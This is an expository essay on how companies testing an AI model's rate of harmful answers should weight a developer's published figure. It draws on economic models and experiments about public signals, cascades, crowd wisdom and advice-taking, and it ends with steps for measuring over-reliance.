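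Rising costs therefore limit how much publication reduces testing, but they also allow publication to lower welfare. Companies that want to match still over-rely on the figure, and they no longer save enough on testing to make up for it. Under the rising price just described, more precise publication can lower welfare only if r is above 0.75. As costs rise more steeply, this threshold falls towards one half, the threshold in Morris and Shin's original model, where tests are fixed. Ui later extended the analysis to other settings and found that the result depends on the elasticity of marginal cost, the percentage by which the price of extra precision rises when precision rises by 1%.

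Colombo, Femminis and Pavan also show that crowding out makes publication less valuable than it would be if the amount of testing were fixed, whenever recipients test too little from the group's point of view. This is likely if others can use their results. Suppose a regulator collects the raw results of ten companies. Without the developer's figure, it receives 3,360 conversations and can estimate the rate with a variance of 0.40. If each company responds to the figure by dropping 84 conversations, the regulator loses 840 and gains only the developer's 84. The variance of its estimate rises to about 0.52, although no company's own estimate is less accurate.

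### Forecasters and central banks

A forecaster has even less reason to do research if the authority also controls what the forecaster is trying to predict. *Optimal Information Acquisition Under Intervention* (Nieto-Barthaburu, 2026) models a forecaster who has to predict inflation while a central bank tries to hold it at 2%. If the bank is well informed and can offset most shocks, inflation will stay close to 2%, so the forecaster can predict 2% without doing more research.

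In this model, better public information can either reduce or increase the forecaster's research. It replaces some of what the forecaster would have found out, but it also leads the bank to rely less on its own private information. The bank then offsets shocks less fully, which leaves more variation in inflation to predict. Research can also fall or rise if the bank publishes its private information. The forecaster learns about the economy without doing research, but can also account for the bank's action exactly, which makes it more useful to know the underlying shock.

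Nieto-Barthaburu cites a 2010 study by Patton and Timmermann, which found that professional forecasts of US growth and inflation differ very little over short horizons and somewhat more over long ones. Patton and Timmermann concluded that the forecasters have essentially no private information, and that their long-range forecasts differ because the forecasters start from different beliefs or use different models.

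This finding is consistent with crowding out, but it does not show that central-bank communication makes private forecasts less accurate. Forecasters would also agree if public statistics already contained nearly everything worth knowing. A direct test would compare forecast errors with and without the bank's publications under otherwise similar conditions. Such a comparison is difficult because a bank that changes how it communicates may also change how inflation behaves.

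### Copying

A company can run its full test and still ignore the result. In an information cascade, people sensibly set aside their own evidence because other people's decisions seem to outweigh it. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain the idea with a simple model in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*. Suppose companies decide in turn whether to install a new AI model, which is equally likely to be safe enough or not. Each company runs a test that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and sees what earlier companies decided but not their test results.

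1. The first company follows its own test, so its decision reveals its result.
2. The second company does the same as the first if its own test agrees. If not, the two results cancel out and it tosses a coin.
3. Suppose both have installed the model. The third company knows that the first had a good result and that the second probably did too. This outweighs one bad result of its own, so it installs the model whatever its test shows.
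4. The fourth company learns nothing from the third's decision. It is in the same position as the third and also installs the model, as does every company after it.

If the first two companies make different decisions, their results cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first. With tests of this quality, the first two make the same decision 79% of the time, so a cascade usually starts with the third company. The companies eventually settle on the right decision about 75% of the time, only slightly more often than if each had relied on its own test. If companies could see one another's test results, later ones would almost always be right. The order of the results also affects the outcome. If the first four tests come out good, good, bad, bad, everyone installs the model, but if they come out in the opposite order, everyone rejects it.

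Now suppose that an authority announces its own verdict before anyone decides, and that its verdicts are right 71% of the time. The first company follows the announcement even if its own test disagrees, because the announcement is slightly more reliable. The second company therefore learns nothing about the first company's test from its decision, so it follows the announcement too, as does every later company. The cascade starts at once, and the companies are right 71% of the time however many of them run tests.

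Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that everyone can expect a lower payoff than without the announcement. With these numbers, this holds only from the third company onwards. Without the announcement, the third would have been right about 74% of the time and later companies about 75%. The first two gain slightly, because each would have been right only 70% of the time. An announcement that was right more than about 75% of the time would help the later companies too.

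The authority in this example is slightly more accurate than each company's own test. In the same model, an authority that is less accurate than those tests has the opposite effect. If its announcement is right 60% of the time, the first company still follows its own test, so the others can infer the test result from its decision. The announcement adds a little more evidence, and the companies eventually settle on the right decision about 78% of the time. A noisy announcement starts a harmful cascade only if recipients overrate it. If they all believed it was more reliable than their own tests, they would follow it and be right only 60% of the time.

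Cascades also depend on how much a company's decision reveals about what it knows, and a yes-or-no choice reveals little. If a company instead publishes a final estimate of 16.4%, and others know that it gave the developer's 10% a weight of 0.2, they can work out that its own test gave 18%. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that cascades usually disappear when people can choose from a continuous range.

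A few more options don't always help, though. Suppose a company can approve the model, reject it or approve it for half its customers, and that its loss is the squared distance from the right decision, where full approval and rejection are a distance of 1 apart. If its test is right 70% of the time, following the result gives an expected loss of 0.30, while the middle option gives 0.25. The first company therefore chooses the middle option whatever its test shows, and every other company copies it. With five evenly spaced options, the typical distance between the eventual choice and the right decision falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2.

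Bikhchandani and colleagues cite evidence that patients waiting for a transplant refuse good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them. They also describe field experiments at the Chicago Board of Trade in which investors followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own information.

Some institutions guard against copying by having their most senior members speak last. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, and US Navy courts use a similar order. An authority could likewise wait to publish its estimate until recipients have recorded their own views. Even a late announcement can correct a mistaken cascade, because a cascade is based on only slightly more evidence than a single test. In the simple model, one public result as reliable as a private test may be enough to make people use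 their own evidence again.

### One error in ten estimates

Even if every company runs full tests and copies nobody, the developer's figure can make the average of their estimates less accurate. A regulator might use this average to set an industry standard. If ten companies rely only on their own tests, their independent errors largely cancel, and the average has an expected squared error of 4/10, or 0.40.

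If each company gives the developer's figure the individually best weight of 0.2, its own expected squared error falls from 4 to 3.2. But all ten estimates now contain one fifth of the developer's error, which does not cancel. The expected squared error of the average is

0.2² × 16 + 0.8² × 0.40 = 0.64 + 0.256 ≈ 0.90

This is more than twice the average's error without the figure, which is 0.40. The usual formula, with the group's variance in place of a single company's, gives the best weight for the average as 0.40/(0.40 + 16), or about 0.024. At that weight, the error of the average falls only from 0.40 to 0.39, so the developer's figure adds almost nothing to what the ten companies already know together.

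For any group, the squared error of the average estimate equals the members' average squared error minus their diversity, which is the average squared distance of their estimates from the group's average. The published figure makes the companies' individual estimates more accurate, but it reduces their diversity by more than it reduces their average squared error, so the average of their estimates becomes less accurate.

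| Weight each company gives the figure | Average squared error of the companies | Diversity | Squared error of their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.40 |
| 0.024 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.90 |

A weight of 0.2 slightly improves the average of two companies' estimates but worsens the average of three or more. The shared part of the error stays at 0.64 however many companies take part, so the average from a thousand companies that each used the figure correctly is less accurate than the average from seven that never saw it.

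A company that needs the estimate only for its own decisions should still use a weight of 0.2. If it lowered the weight to 0.024, it would give up most of its own gain to benefit whoever uses the average. The regulator can instead ask the companies for their original test results. If it has only their final estimates but knows that they all used 0.2, it can subtract the developer's contribution. For example, if the final estimates average 16.4%, the original tests must have averaged (16.4 − 0.2 × 10)/0.8 = 18%. The regulator can't do this reliably without knowing the weights.

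### Experiments on shared information

In the best-known experiment on how shared information affects a group's estimates, sharing made the estimates less diverse but did not increase the error of their average. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, 2011) recruited 144 students in Zurich and divided them into 12 groups of 12. Participants answered six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006, and gave five successive estimates for each. For two questions they saw no one else's estimates, for two they saw the group's average after each round, and for two they saw everyone's estimates. The researchers paid them for accuracy, not for agreement.

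When participants in a study by Lorenz and colleagues could see others' answers, their estimates moved much closer together, but the group's overall estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The range of answers also shifted so that the truth lay nearer its edge. On a scale from 0, when the truth lay outside the range, to 6, when it lay in the middle, seeing others' answers lowered the score by about one point. Participants nevertheless became more confident. An outsider who took their agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been misled.

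The group's error was unlikely to rise in this experiment because participants saw their own group's answers. If everyone moves the same proportion of the way towards the group's average, the average doesn't change. The developer's figure, by contrast, introduces an error from outside the group.

The average that participants saw did resemble a noisy published figure in one respect, though, because a few enormous guesses inflated it. For the murder question, the arithmetic mean of the first estimates was 838, and the true answer was 198. Lorenz and colleagues measured the group's accuracy with the geometric mean, which was 174 and is much less affected by such guesses. Since typical answers were too low, seeing an inflated average pulled them up towards the truth, and the group's error fell slightly. Lorenz and colleagues warn that this might not happen with other questions.

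Later research has tried to work out when sharing estimates helps. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduced the earlier results with a simple mathematical model and argued that whether social influence helps or harms depends on how diverse and how accurate the group is at the start. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* points out that influence concentrates opinion around the wrong value in a biased crowd, and proposes using differences in how strongly people resist influence. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect depends on both the distribution of first estimates and how centralized the network is, meaning how far influence is concentrated in a few people. An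 authority that everyone reads makes a network highly centralized.

*Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, a 2026 preprint by Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues, comes closer to isolating the effect of a shared error. The researchers put 600 people into groups of four and asked them to estimate a room's temperature over 25 rounds. Participants saw a thermometer that was always right, although the instructions warned that it might not be. From the second round, they also saw the other members' previous estimates. Some groups saw these accurately. In others, the researchers added random errors of up to 5 units, either separately for each reader or once, so that everyone saw the same altered number.

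Groups with shared errors closely agreed on a wrong temperature in 21.7% of rounds, compared with 10.0% for groups with separate errors (p = 0.016). Participants gave other people's estimates a weight of roughly 0.5 in both conditions, so greater trust in the shared numbers doesn't seem to explain the difference. But groups that saw accurate numbers agreed on a wrong temperature in 16.2% of rounds, which was not significantly different from the rate with shared errors. The experiment is therefore good evidence that shared errors do more harm than separate errors of the same size, but weak evidence that they do more harm than no added error.

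The strongest field evidence comes from Estimize, a website where professional analysts, amateurs and students forecast companies' earnings. In *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds*, Da and Huang tracked how much public information users viewed before making a forecast. Users who viewed more gave less weight to their private information. Their own forecasts became more accurate, but the average forecast became less accurate, as in the calculation for the ten companies.

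Users who choose to read more may differ from others in other ways, so Da and Huang also worked with Estimize on experiments that restricted the information available for randomly selected stocks and users. The experiments confirmed that the average was more accurate when forecasts were independent. According to Olin Business School's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019), the Estimize average beat the Wall Street consensus nearly 57% of the time when users could see one another's forecasts and 64% of the time when they couldn't. These percentages don't measure how much more accurate the average was.

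The hidden information came from other users, not from an official body. The closest parallel to an authority is a small number of influential users whose forecasts others weighted heavily. Mendoza College of Business' *Following the crowd* reports that herding had the most impact when these users forecast early. If everyone copied one of them, the average would contain no information beyond that person's forecast.

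Estimize began hiding other users' forecasts in November 2015 because of the experiments. The ten companies could get a similar benefit by recording their own results before reading the developer's report. Each company could then give the developer's figure a weight of 0.2 in its own decisions. The regulator could average the results the companies recorded beforehand and give the developer's figure a weight of 0.024.

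## What people do in experiments

When people combine two estimates and know how noisy each one is, they give the noisier estimate less weight, but still too much. In two experiments, an estimate with four times the error variance of the other got an average weight of about 0.36, although 0.2 would have been the best fixed weight. When the second estimate comes from another person and nobody states its accuracy, people tend to give it too little weight.

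### A public signal with twice the noise

*The predominant role of signal precision in experimental beauty contest* (Cornand and Baeriswyl, 2014) reports the experiment closest to the case of a published estimate that is noisier than your own. In groups of six, 108 participants, mostly students in Lyon, estimated an unknown number in each of 30 rounds. Each participant saw a private signal, equal to the true number plus a random error of up to 10 in either direction, and a public signal shared by the whole group. The public signal's error was up to 5 in a third of the rounds, up to 10 in another third and up to 20 in the rest. Participants knew these ranges and had to choose a number between the two signals. They earned more the closer they came to the true number, which they learned after each round.

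| Largest error in the public signal (private signal: 10) | Average weight participants gave it | Average of the correct weights | Best fixed weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

An error of up to 20 has four times the variance of an error of up to 10, so the noisiest public signal and the private signal have the same variance ratio as the developer's figure and the company's own test. The correct weight varied between rounds instead of always being 0.2, because all errors within the range were equally likely. Suppose the private signal is 500, so the truth lies between 490 and 510. A public signal of 505 puts the truth between 485 and 525. That rules out none of the values from 490 to 510, so the public signal's correct weight is zero, as it is in half of all rounds. If the public signal is 525, the truth must be at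 least 505. The best estimate is then 507.5, the midpoint of the remaining range, and the public signal has a weight of 0.3. Over many draws, the correct weights average about 0.10.

Few people would work this out in every round. The best fixed weight is 0.2, and using it throughout would lose only a little accuracy. On the scale of the running example, where the private signal alone has an expected squared error of 4, varying the weight with each draw reduces the error to 3.0, and the fixed weight reduces it to 3.2. By either standard, participants reacted too weakly to differences in precision.

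Participants seem to have reacted most weakly when the public signal was noisy. When its precision rose, their weights moved on average 54% as far as they should have, but when its precision fell, they moved only 37% as far. Cornand and Baeriswyl call this difference significant, though the p-value they print for it is 0.63. The payments don't explain the weaker reaction, since a wrong weight cost participants more when the public signal was noisy. Cornand and Baeriswyl suggest that people avoid extreme choices when they are more uncertain, and participants did choose the midpoint between the signals more often when the public signal was noisy.

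A fixed weight on the public signal improves accuracy only if it is below 0.4, twice the best fixed weight. The average weight was 0.36, and a participant who used exactly that in every round would have an expected squared error of 3.7 on the same scale, a small gain. If weights instead varied around 0.36 for reasons unrelated to the draw, with a standard deviation of more than about 0.12, the participants would have been more accurate without the public signal. Four of the 18 groups had average weights above 0.4.

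### When matching others also pays

In each round, participants also chose a second number, and this time they earned more for being close to both the truth and the average choice of the rest of their group. Distance from the others' average made up 85% of the penalty in 12 groups (a coordination motive, r, of 0.85) and half of it in the other six (r = 0.5).

Participants then gave the noisiest public signal much more weight, as Morris and Shin's model of recipients who want to agree would predict.

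| Coordination motive (r) | Average weight on the noisiest public signal | Predicted weight | Prediction if everyone uses a fixed weight | Expected squared error (private signal alone = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 4.8 |
| 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 6.6 |

The errors in the last column assume that everyone used the average weight in every round. When matching paid, all 18 groups had average weights above 0.4, so their choices were further from the truth than their private signals alone would have been. This was not necessarily a mistake for the groups with the stronger motive, because players who each use a fixed weight would settle at about 0.63, and these groups averaged 0.61. The groups with the weaker motive averaged 0.48, well above either prediction.

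Cornand and Baeriswyl also describe an earlier experiment by Dale and Morgan (2012), who gave people an additional signal of poor quality. Decisions improved when the extra signal was private, but when it was public, people gave it so much weight that they were worse off.

### How far people think ahead

When private and public signals are equally precise, wanting to match others raises the weight people give the public signal by less than theory predicts. In *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games*, Cornand and Heinemann (2010) had 288 participants play in pairs that changed every round. Both signals had errors of up to 10. When participants were paid only for being close to the truth, they gave the two signals almost exactly equal weight, as they should have. When matching their partner counted for half of the payoff, the public signal's weight rose to between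 0.52 and 0.59, compared with 0.67 in equilibrium. When matching counted for a quarter, the weight was between 0.51 and 0.52, compared with 0.57. In both cases, weights did not move closer to equilibrium with practice.

When participants were paid only for matching their partner's choice, both members of a pair could have earned the maximum by choosing the public number. They still gave their private signals an average weight of about 0.2 in the later rounds.

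Cornand and Heinemann explain these results with limited levels of reasoning. A level-1 player ignores the other player and just estimates the truth. A level-2 player gives the best response to a level-1 player, a level-3 player responds to level 2, and so on, approaching equilibrium as the level rises. When matching counted for half the payoff, level-2 players would give the public signal a weight of 0.625, and nearly every group gave it less.

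Participants also underestimated how much a public signal reveals about other people's beliefs. Cornand and Heinemann asked them to predict their partner's estimate of the truth. The public signal should get a weight of 0.75 in this prediction because the partner also sees it. Participants who had already played the matching games gave it 0.72 on average, but those who answered before playing gave it only 0.57. This mistake was too small to explain the low weights in the games by itself. Cornand and Heinemann's *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information* (2015) reports that other recent experiments also found lower weights on public signals than theory predicts.

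These results seem to weaken the case for keeping quiet. In Morris and Shin's model, a level-2 recipient gives the published figure a weight of

w* + r·w*·(1 − w*)

The weight that level-2 recipients use is always less than the break-even weight of 2w*, because r·(1 − w*) is less than 1. Publication therefore always makes them more accurate than they would be without it. With r = 0.75, the companies in the running example would use a weight of 0.32 instead of the equilibrium weight of 0.5, and their expected squared error would be about 3.5 instead of 5. Cornand and Heinemann also show that making the figure more precise never lowers welfare when recipients reason in this way.

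However, this argument assumes that a level-1 recipient gives the figure its best weight. That was true in their experiment, where both signals were equally precise, but not in Cornand and Baeriswyl's rounds with a noisy public signal, where people who cared only about the truth already gave it a weight of 0.36. For someone who makes the same mistake about precision, the best response to others who use 0.36 is 0.48 when r is 0.5 and 0.56 when r is 0.85. Both weights are close to those the groups chose and above the break-even weight of 0.4. Starting from 0.36, a coordination motive of only about 0.17 is enough to push a level-2 recipient past break-even. Limited reasoning therefore gives little protection when the authority is the noisier source.

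### Averages that hide individual mistakes

People can look like good statisticians as a group even when few of them weight the evidence well. In *Signal extraction*, Bao and Duffy (2020) asked 96 students in Singapore to forecast a number drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a variance of 1. Each student also saw a private signal of the number. The known mean served as the public signal, although no authority had published it. The private signal's error variance was 1 in the first five rounds, 0.25 in the next five and 4 in the last five.

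Half of the students chose the weight for each signal with a slider. Over all 15 rounds, they gave the public signal an average weight of 0.48, close to the correct average of 0.5. But they gave it too much weight when the private signal was four times as precise as the public one (0.36 instead of 0.2) and too little when the private signal was four times as noisy (0.62 instead of 0.8).

The students' average weight of 0.36 is below the break-even weight of 0.4, but their forecasts were still less accurate than if they had ignored the public signal. In those rounds, ignoring it would have given an expected squared error of 0.25, and weighting it correctly would have given 0.20. The mean squared difference between the students' forecasts and the correct ones was 0.078, which brings their expected squared error to about 0.28. Their average weight accounts for less than half of that 0.078. The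 rest is what we would expect if individual weights varied around the average with a standard deviation of about 0.2. If Cornand and Baeriswyl's participants varied as much, they too would have been better off without the noisy public signal.

The other students typed in a forecast directly. Their median weights on the public signal were closer to the correct ones, at 0.16 when 0.2 was best and 0.69 when 0.8 was best, but individually they did much worse than the students with sliders. In 44% of cases, their forecast didn't lie between the two signals. When the private signal was more precise, their average squared distance from the correct forecast was 1.08, more than four times what it would have been if they had copied that signal. A few wild forecasts can raise this average a lot, but two thirds of these students gave a forecast outside the two signals more than five times in 15 rounds.

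### Overreaction to weak evidence

These results may reflect a reluctance to use extreme weights, or people may misjudge how informative a signal is. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested the second explanation with a simpler task, with no choice between sources. In the main part of their experiment, 500 people saw a single signal and then judged which of two equally likely possibilities was true. The researchers told them how often the signal was right, and used 16 levels of accuracy.

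A signal that is right 90% of the time should make a person 90% sure. Participants reacted too weakly to signals that were right at least two thirds of the time and too strongly to signals that were right less than 60% of the time, with the switch at about 64%. They treated very weak signals as if they were twice as strong as they were. Most earlier experiments had used only strong signals, which helps explain why researchers had concluded that people generally react too little to evidence.

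Augenblick and colleagues fitted the results with a curve that gives the strength S′ that people perceive when the true strength is S:

S′ = 0.88 × S^0.76

Strength here is the logarithm of the odds that the signal is right. Because the power is below 1, perceived strength changes less than true strength does. On this curve, people treat a signal that is right 90% of the time as if it were right about 83% of the time, and one that is right 55% of the time as if it were right about 56.5%. The researchers think people perceive strength imprecisely and so guess closer to a middling value. In support of this, people who perceived signals less consistently made larger mistakes in both directions, as did those who scored lower on a test of careful reasoning.

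In this task, participants who had already completed more rounds made smaller mistakes. Participants in Cornand and Baeriswyl's experiment showed no sign of improvement over ten rounds at the same noise level. They learned the true number each time, but single results are a poor guide to the right weight.

Augenblick and colleagues also looked for the same pattern where the stakes are higher, in over 5 million transactions from a sports betting market and in the prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. Nobody knows how informative each piece of news in these markets is, so they used a general property of correct beliefs. Someone who thinks an event has a 50% chance has an uncertainty of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which falls to zero when the outcome is known. If the person updates correctly, the squared changes in their belief along the way must add up to 0.25 on average. More movement than that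 is a sign of overreaction.

Prices moved too much when the outcome was far away and news revealed little about it. Close to the outcome, when news was more informative, they moved too little or about the right amount. This evidence is less direct than the experiment, because prices also depend on how much risk traders will accept, and time to the outcome is only a rough guide to how informative the news is. But it suggests that money and expertise don't remove the bias.

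A published figure that is much noisier than the recipient's own estimate is weak evidence of this kind. Overreacting to it does more harm when the recipient already has a better estimate, because giving the published figure more weight means giving the better estimate less.

### Signals that share an error

People are also bad at noticing when several signals contain the same mistake. Hossain and Okui (2019), in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, gave participants ten forecasts of a company's earnings, split into two groups, in each of 50 rounds. In one version, each forecast in group A had an independent error with a variance of 500. Each forecast in group B had a lower variance of 265, but 250 of that came from an error shared by the whole group. The researchers explained this to participants and showed them the average of each group.

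Suppose five forecasts come from each group. Averaging cuts the variance for group A to 100, but only to 253 for group B, because the shared error doesn't cancel. Group B's average should therefore get a weight of 0.28. Someone who ignores the correlation will think the variance of group B's average is 265/5 = 53 and give it a weight of 0.65. This is above the break-even weight of 0.57, so they would do better to ignore group B.

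Participants gave too much weight to strongly and moderately correlated forecasts but too little to weakly correlated ones. Hossain and Okui explain both results by two mistakes. They estimate that participants ignored correlation almost completely and overestimated the precision of all the averages. When both groups had independent errors, participants gave too much weight to the less precise group, the same weak response to precision seen in the other experiments.

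Hossain and Okui cite a 2017 study by Enke and Zimmermann in which the correlation came from repeated information. People neglected this correlation too, but did better when the researchers made them notice the repetition. A company that sees the developer's 10% repeated in several places may need the same prompt.

### Advice from other people

Research on advice has found very different results. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. He then showed them another student's answer to each question and let them revise their own. Students earned a bonus for accurate final answers but received no feedback during the experiment.

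The 30 participants in Yaniv's experiment gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of them gave it a weight below 0.5. The advisers were about as accurate as the participants. By comparing the answers with the true dates, Yaniv estimated that the best weight would have averaged about 0.44. He cites similar results from other researchers. In an experiment by Harvey and Fischer, people moved 20–30% of the way towards an adviser's estimate. In one by Lim and O'Connor, people gave their own forecast about twice the weight of a statistical one, so the habit isn't confined to advice from other people.

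Students who knew more gave advice less weight. The weight was 0.20 for those with smaller errors on their first answers and 0.33 for those with larger errors. In two further studies, students who knew more also gave distant advice less weight than advice close to their own answer. In one of these studies, their weight fell from 0.33 to 0.17. Giving distant advice less weight can be reasonable when nobody knows how accurate an adviser is, but when the error variances are known, the best weight doesn't depend on the distance.

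Discounting advice made the students only slightly less accurate. Using the advice reduced their average error from 56 to 45 years. Yaniv calculated that raising the weight on advice by 0.17 on every question would have reduced the remaining error by only another 3–6%, which was not statistically significant.

### Why people overuse public signals but discount advice

Weak sensitivity to precision can't explain why people discount advice. It pulls weights towards 0.5, so students whose best weight on advice was 0.44 should have given it a weight near 0.5, but they gave it 0.27. Cornand and Heinemann's participants did give about half the weight to each of two equally precise signals, so the two kinds of experiment must differ in something other than precision.

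People do not give a number extra weight simply because everyone can see it, at least when only accuracy matters. In rounds where the public and private signals were equally precise, weighting by precision alone would give the public signal a weight of 0.5. It received 0.51 in Cornand and Baeriswyl's experiment and between 0.47 and 0.50 in Cornand and Heinemann's. Publicity had a clear effect only when participants also earned money for matching others.

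However, this effect can carry over to later decisions. After 40 rounds of games that paid participants for matching each other, Cornand and Heinemann asked them to estimate the truth again, and they gave the public signal a weight of 0.53, compared with 0.49 at the start. Participants who answered the same question before playing the matching games showed no such shift. A wish to match others can also change what people look at. In *Double overreaction in beauty-contests with information acquisition* (Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand, 2019), participants divided their attention between two sources, and the more attention they gave a source, the more clearly they saw it. Payment for matching made them give the more widely shared source more attention and more weight, though both effects were weaker than theory predicts.

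A better explanation is that participants in the signal experiments knew how noisy each source was, while Yaniv's students had to guess how good their advisers were. A weight of 0.27 is correct for an adviser with 2.7 times your own error variance, and a weight of 0.44 is correct for one with about 1.3 times. To discount advice as much as they did, the students only had to overestimate the advisers' relative variance by a factor of about two. Yaniv's account suggests they may have done so because people know the reasons behind their own answer but not those behind someone else's, so their own seems better supported.

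People may favor their own estimate even when they are told the noise levels. In a second part of Hossain and Okui's experiment, participants saw the average of everyone's predictions and could then revise their own. This average already included their own prediction, so they should have adopted it. They still gave their own prediction a weight of 19–26%, although they knew exactly how the researchers had generated the signals. They may have been attached to their own predictions, but weak sensitivity to precision would have the same effect, because it keeps people's weights away from 0 and 1.

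Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, separated attachment from the other explanations more clearly. They asked students to estimate the calories in various foods. Some students knew which food the question was about, made their own estimate and then saw five others. The rest saw six estimates by other people for a food identified only by a letter, so they had no basis for their own opinion. These students weighted the six estimates more evenly and were less confident but more accurate, with an average error of 66 calories, compared with 76 for students who knew the food. Students who knew the food left their first estimate unchanged 52.5% of the time. A simple average of the six estimates would have been more accurate than either group, with an error of about 55 calories.

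In a second study, nobody had to state an initial estimate, and both groups saw six estimates by other people. The only difference was that one group knew the name of the food. Despite this extra information, its average error was again 76 calories, compared with 66 for the other group. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel conclude that people form an opinion even when nobody asks for one, and then favour the estimates that are close to it.

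Participants in the signal experiments had much less reason to be attached to their "own" estimate, because a computer had given it to them and they had no more grounds for it than for the public signal. This difference and the stated noise levels probably explain most of the contrast, although none of these experiments varied the two separately. To do that, researchers would have to let people work out their own estimate, give them a published figure with four times the error variance, and tell only some of them how noisy each estimate was.

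The company's position combines features of both kinds of experiment. It designed and ran its own test, like a student who has worked out an answer, so it may discount the developer's figure. If it also knows both standard errors, it may respond to them too weakly and give the figure too much weight. These tendencies push in opposite directions, so we can't predict from the experiments which way a particular company will err. The experiments do show that the two errors differ greatly in how much they reduce accuracy. If the company's weights average 0.1, half the best weight, its expected squared error is 3.4. If they average 0.36 and vary as much as those of Bao and Duffy's students with sliders, it is about 4.5, compared with 4 for a company that never reads the developer's report.

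## How a recipient can test whether it over-relies on the published figure

A company can find out from its own records whether it gives the developer's figure too much weight or too little. The steps, in order, are:

1. Write down the own estimate before seeing the published figure.
2. Read the published figure, settle on a final estimate and write down both.
3. Calculate the weight applied.
4. When the truth becomes known, test whether the errors of the final estimates depend on the gap between the published figure and the own estimate.
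5. If the truth never becomes known, compare the applied weight with a best weight from another source.

The first two steps cost almost nothing, but nobody can go back and do them later.

### Recording the own estimate first

People can't reliably set aside a number they have already seen. Koehler and Beauregard (2006), in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another’s Hypothesis*, asked 88 students to date 100 historical events, such as the completion of the Empire State Building. Each event came with a guess from an earlier participant of middling accuracy. Half of the students answered before they saw the guess. The other half saw the guess first and were told to give the answer they would have given without it. Everyone then gave a final answer, which could take the guess into account.

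The students who had already seen the guess gave "own" answers that were a median of 20 years away from it, compared with 55 years for the others. On average, they also put the chance that the true date lay within a set range around the guess at 54%, compared with 49% for the others, although the range contained the true date for only 15 of the 100 events. Koehler and Beauregard call this an illusion of confirmation, in which people treat the closeness of the guess to their own answer as support for the guess, without noticing that the guess helped produce their answer. In an earlier experiment, some students rated how much the guess had influenced them. They most often chose the highest rating, but they were just as confident in the guess as students who gave no rating.

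This contamination also hides over-reliance. The students who saw the guess first gave final answers a median of 12 years from it, compared with 21 for the others. Yet the weight they gave the guess, calculated from their recorded answers, was 0.32, compared with 0.38 for the others, a difference that was not significant. The calculation missed much of their movement towards the guess because it happened before they wrote anything down.

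The same could happen to the company. Suppose it would have estimated 18% on its own, but it reads the developer's 10% first, and this pulls its estimate two fifths of the way, to 14.8%. It then gives the developer's figure the best weight, 0.2, and arrives at about 13.8%. The company records a weight of 0.2, but its total move from 18% to 13.8% is equivalent to a weight of 0.52, well above the break-even weight of 0.4.

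An estimate based on a count of harmful answers is harder to distort than a guess at a date. But someone still has to choose which conversations to sample and how to grade borderline answers, and they should do both before reading the developer's report. If the report is already out, the company can leave these choices to people who haven't read it.

### Measuring the weight applied

With all three numbers on file, the company can calculate the weight it gave the published figure:

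applied weight = (final − own) / (published − own)

If its own estimate was 18%, the published figure 10% and the final estimate 14%, the weight is −4/−8, or 0.5.

This ratio is unstable when the two estimates nearly agree, because a small change in the final estimate then changes the ratio a lot. Suppose the company always intends a weight of 0.2 but rounds its final estimates to whole percentages. If the published figure is 10%, the company rounds 16.4% to 16%, and the measured weight is 0.25. If the published figure is 15%, it rounds 17.4% to 17%, and the measured weight is 0.33. If the published figure is 17%, it rounds 17.8% back to its own estimate of 18%, and the measured weight is zero. When the two estimates are equal, the ratio is undefined. With the standard errors in the example, the two estimates would differ by less than 1 point in about 18% of cases.

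Koehler and Beauregard left out cases where the ratio was undefined or fell outside the range from 0 to 1, which made up 17% of their data. That removes the most extreme values but also discards real behaviour, such as moving past the adviser's estimate. A better method is to plot each shift (final minus own estimate) against the gap (published minus own estimate) and fit a straight line. The slope is a pooled weight, in which cases with wide gaps count for more. Over 20 cases, rounding to whole percentages would typically change this weight by about 0.015.

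Wide gaps should have this extra influence because a wrong weight causes the largest errors there. The company should still check whether its weight changes with the size of the gap. In some of the experiments that *Context of advice* reviews, people gave less weight to advice that was further from their own estimate. In others they gave it more weight, or gave the most weight to advice at a moderate distance.

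### Comparing the errors with the gaps

The applied weight shows how far the company moved towards the published figure, but not whether that was too far. If the true values later become known, the company can test this by fitting a straight line that predicts its final error (the true value minus its final estimate) from the gap (the published figure minus its own initial estimate). If it relies too much on the published figure, the slope will tend to be negative, because the true value will tend to lie back towards the company's initial estimate.

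To see what the slope measures, split the final error into two parts:

truth − final = (truth − own) − w·(published − own)

The second part falls by exactly w for every point of the gap. In the first part, truth minus own is the company's own error with its sign reversed. The gap is the developer's error minus the company's. If the errors are independent, the covariance of truth minus own with the gap is therefore Vx, and the variance of the gap is Vx + Vy. Dividing one by the other gives a slope of Vx/(Vx + Vy), which is the best weight. Putting the two parts together gives

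slope = w* − w

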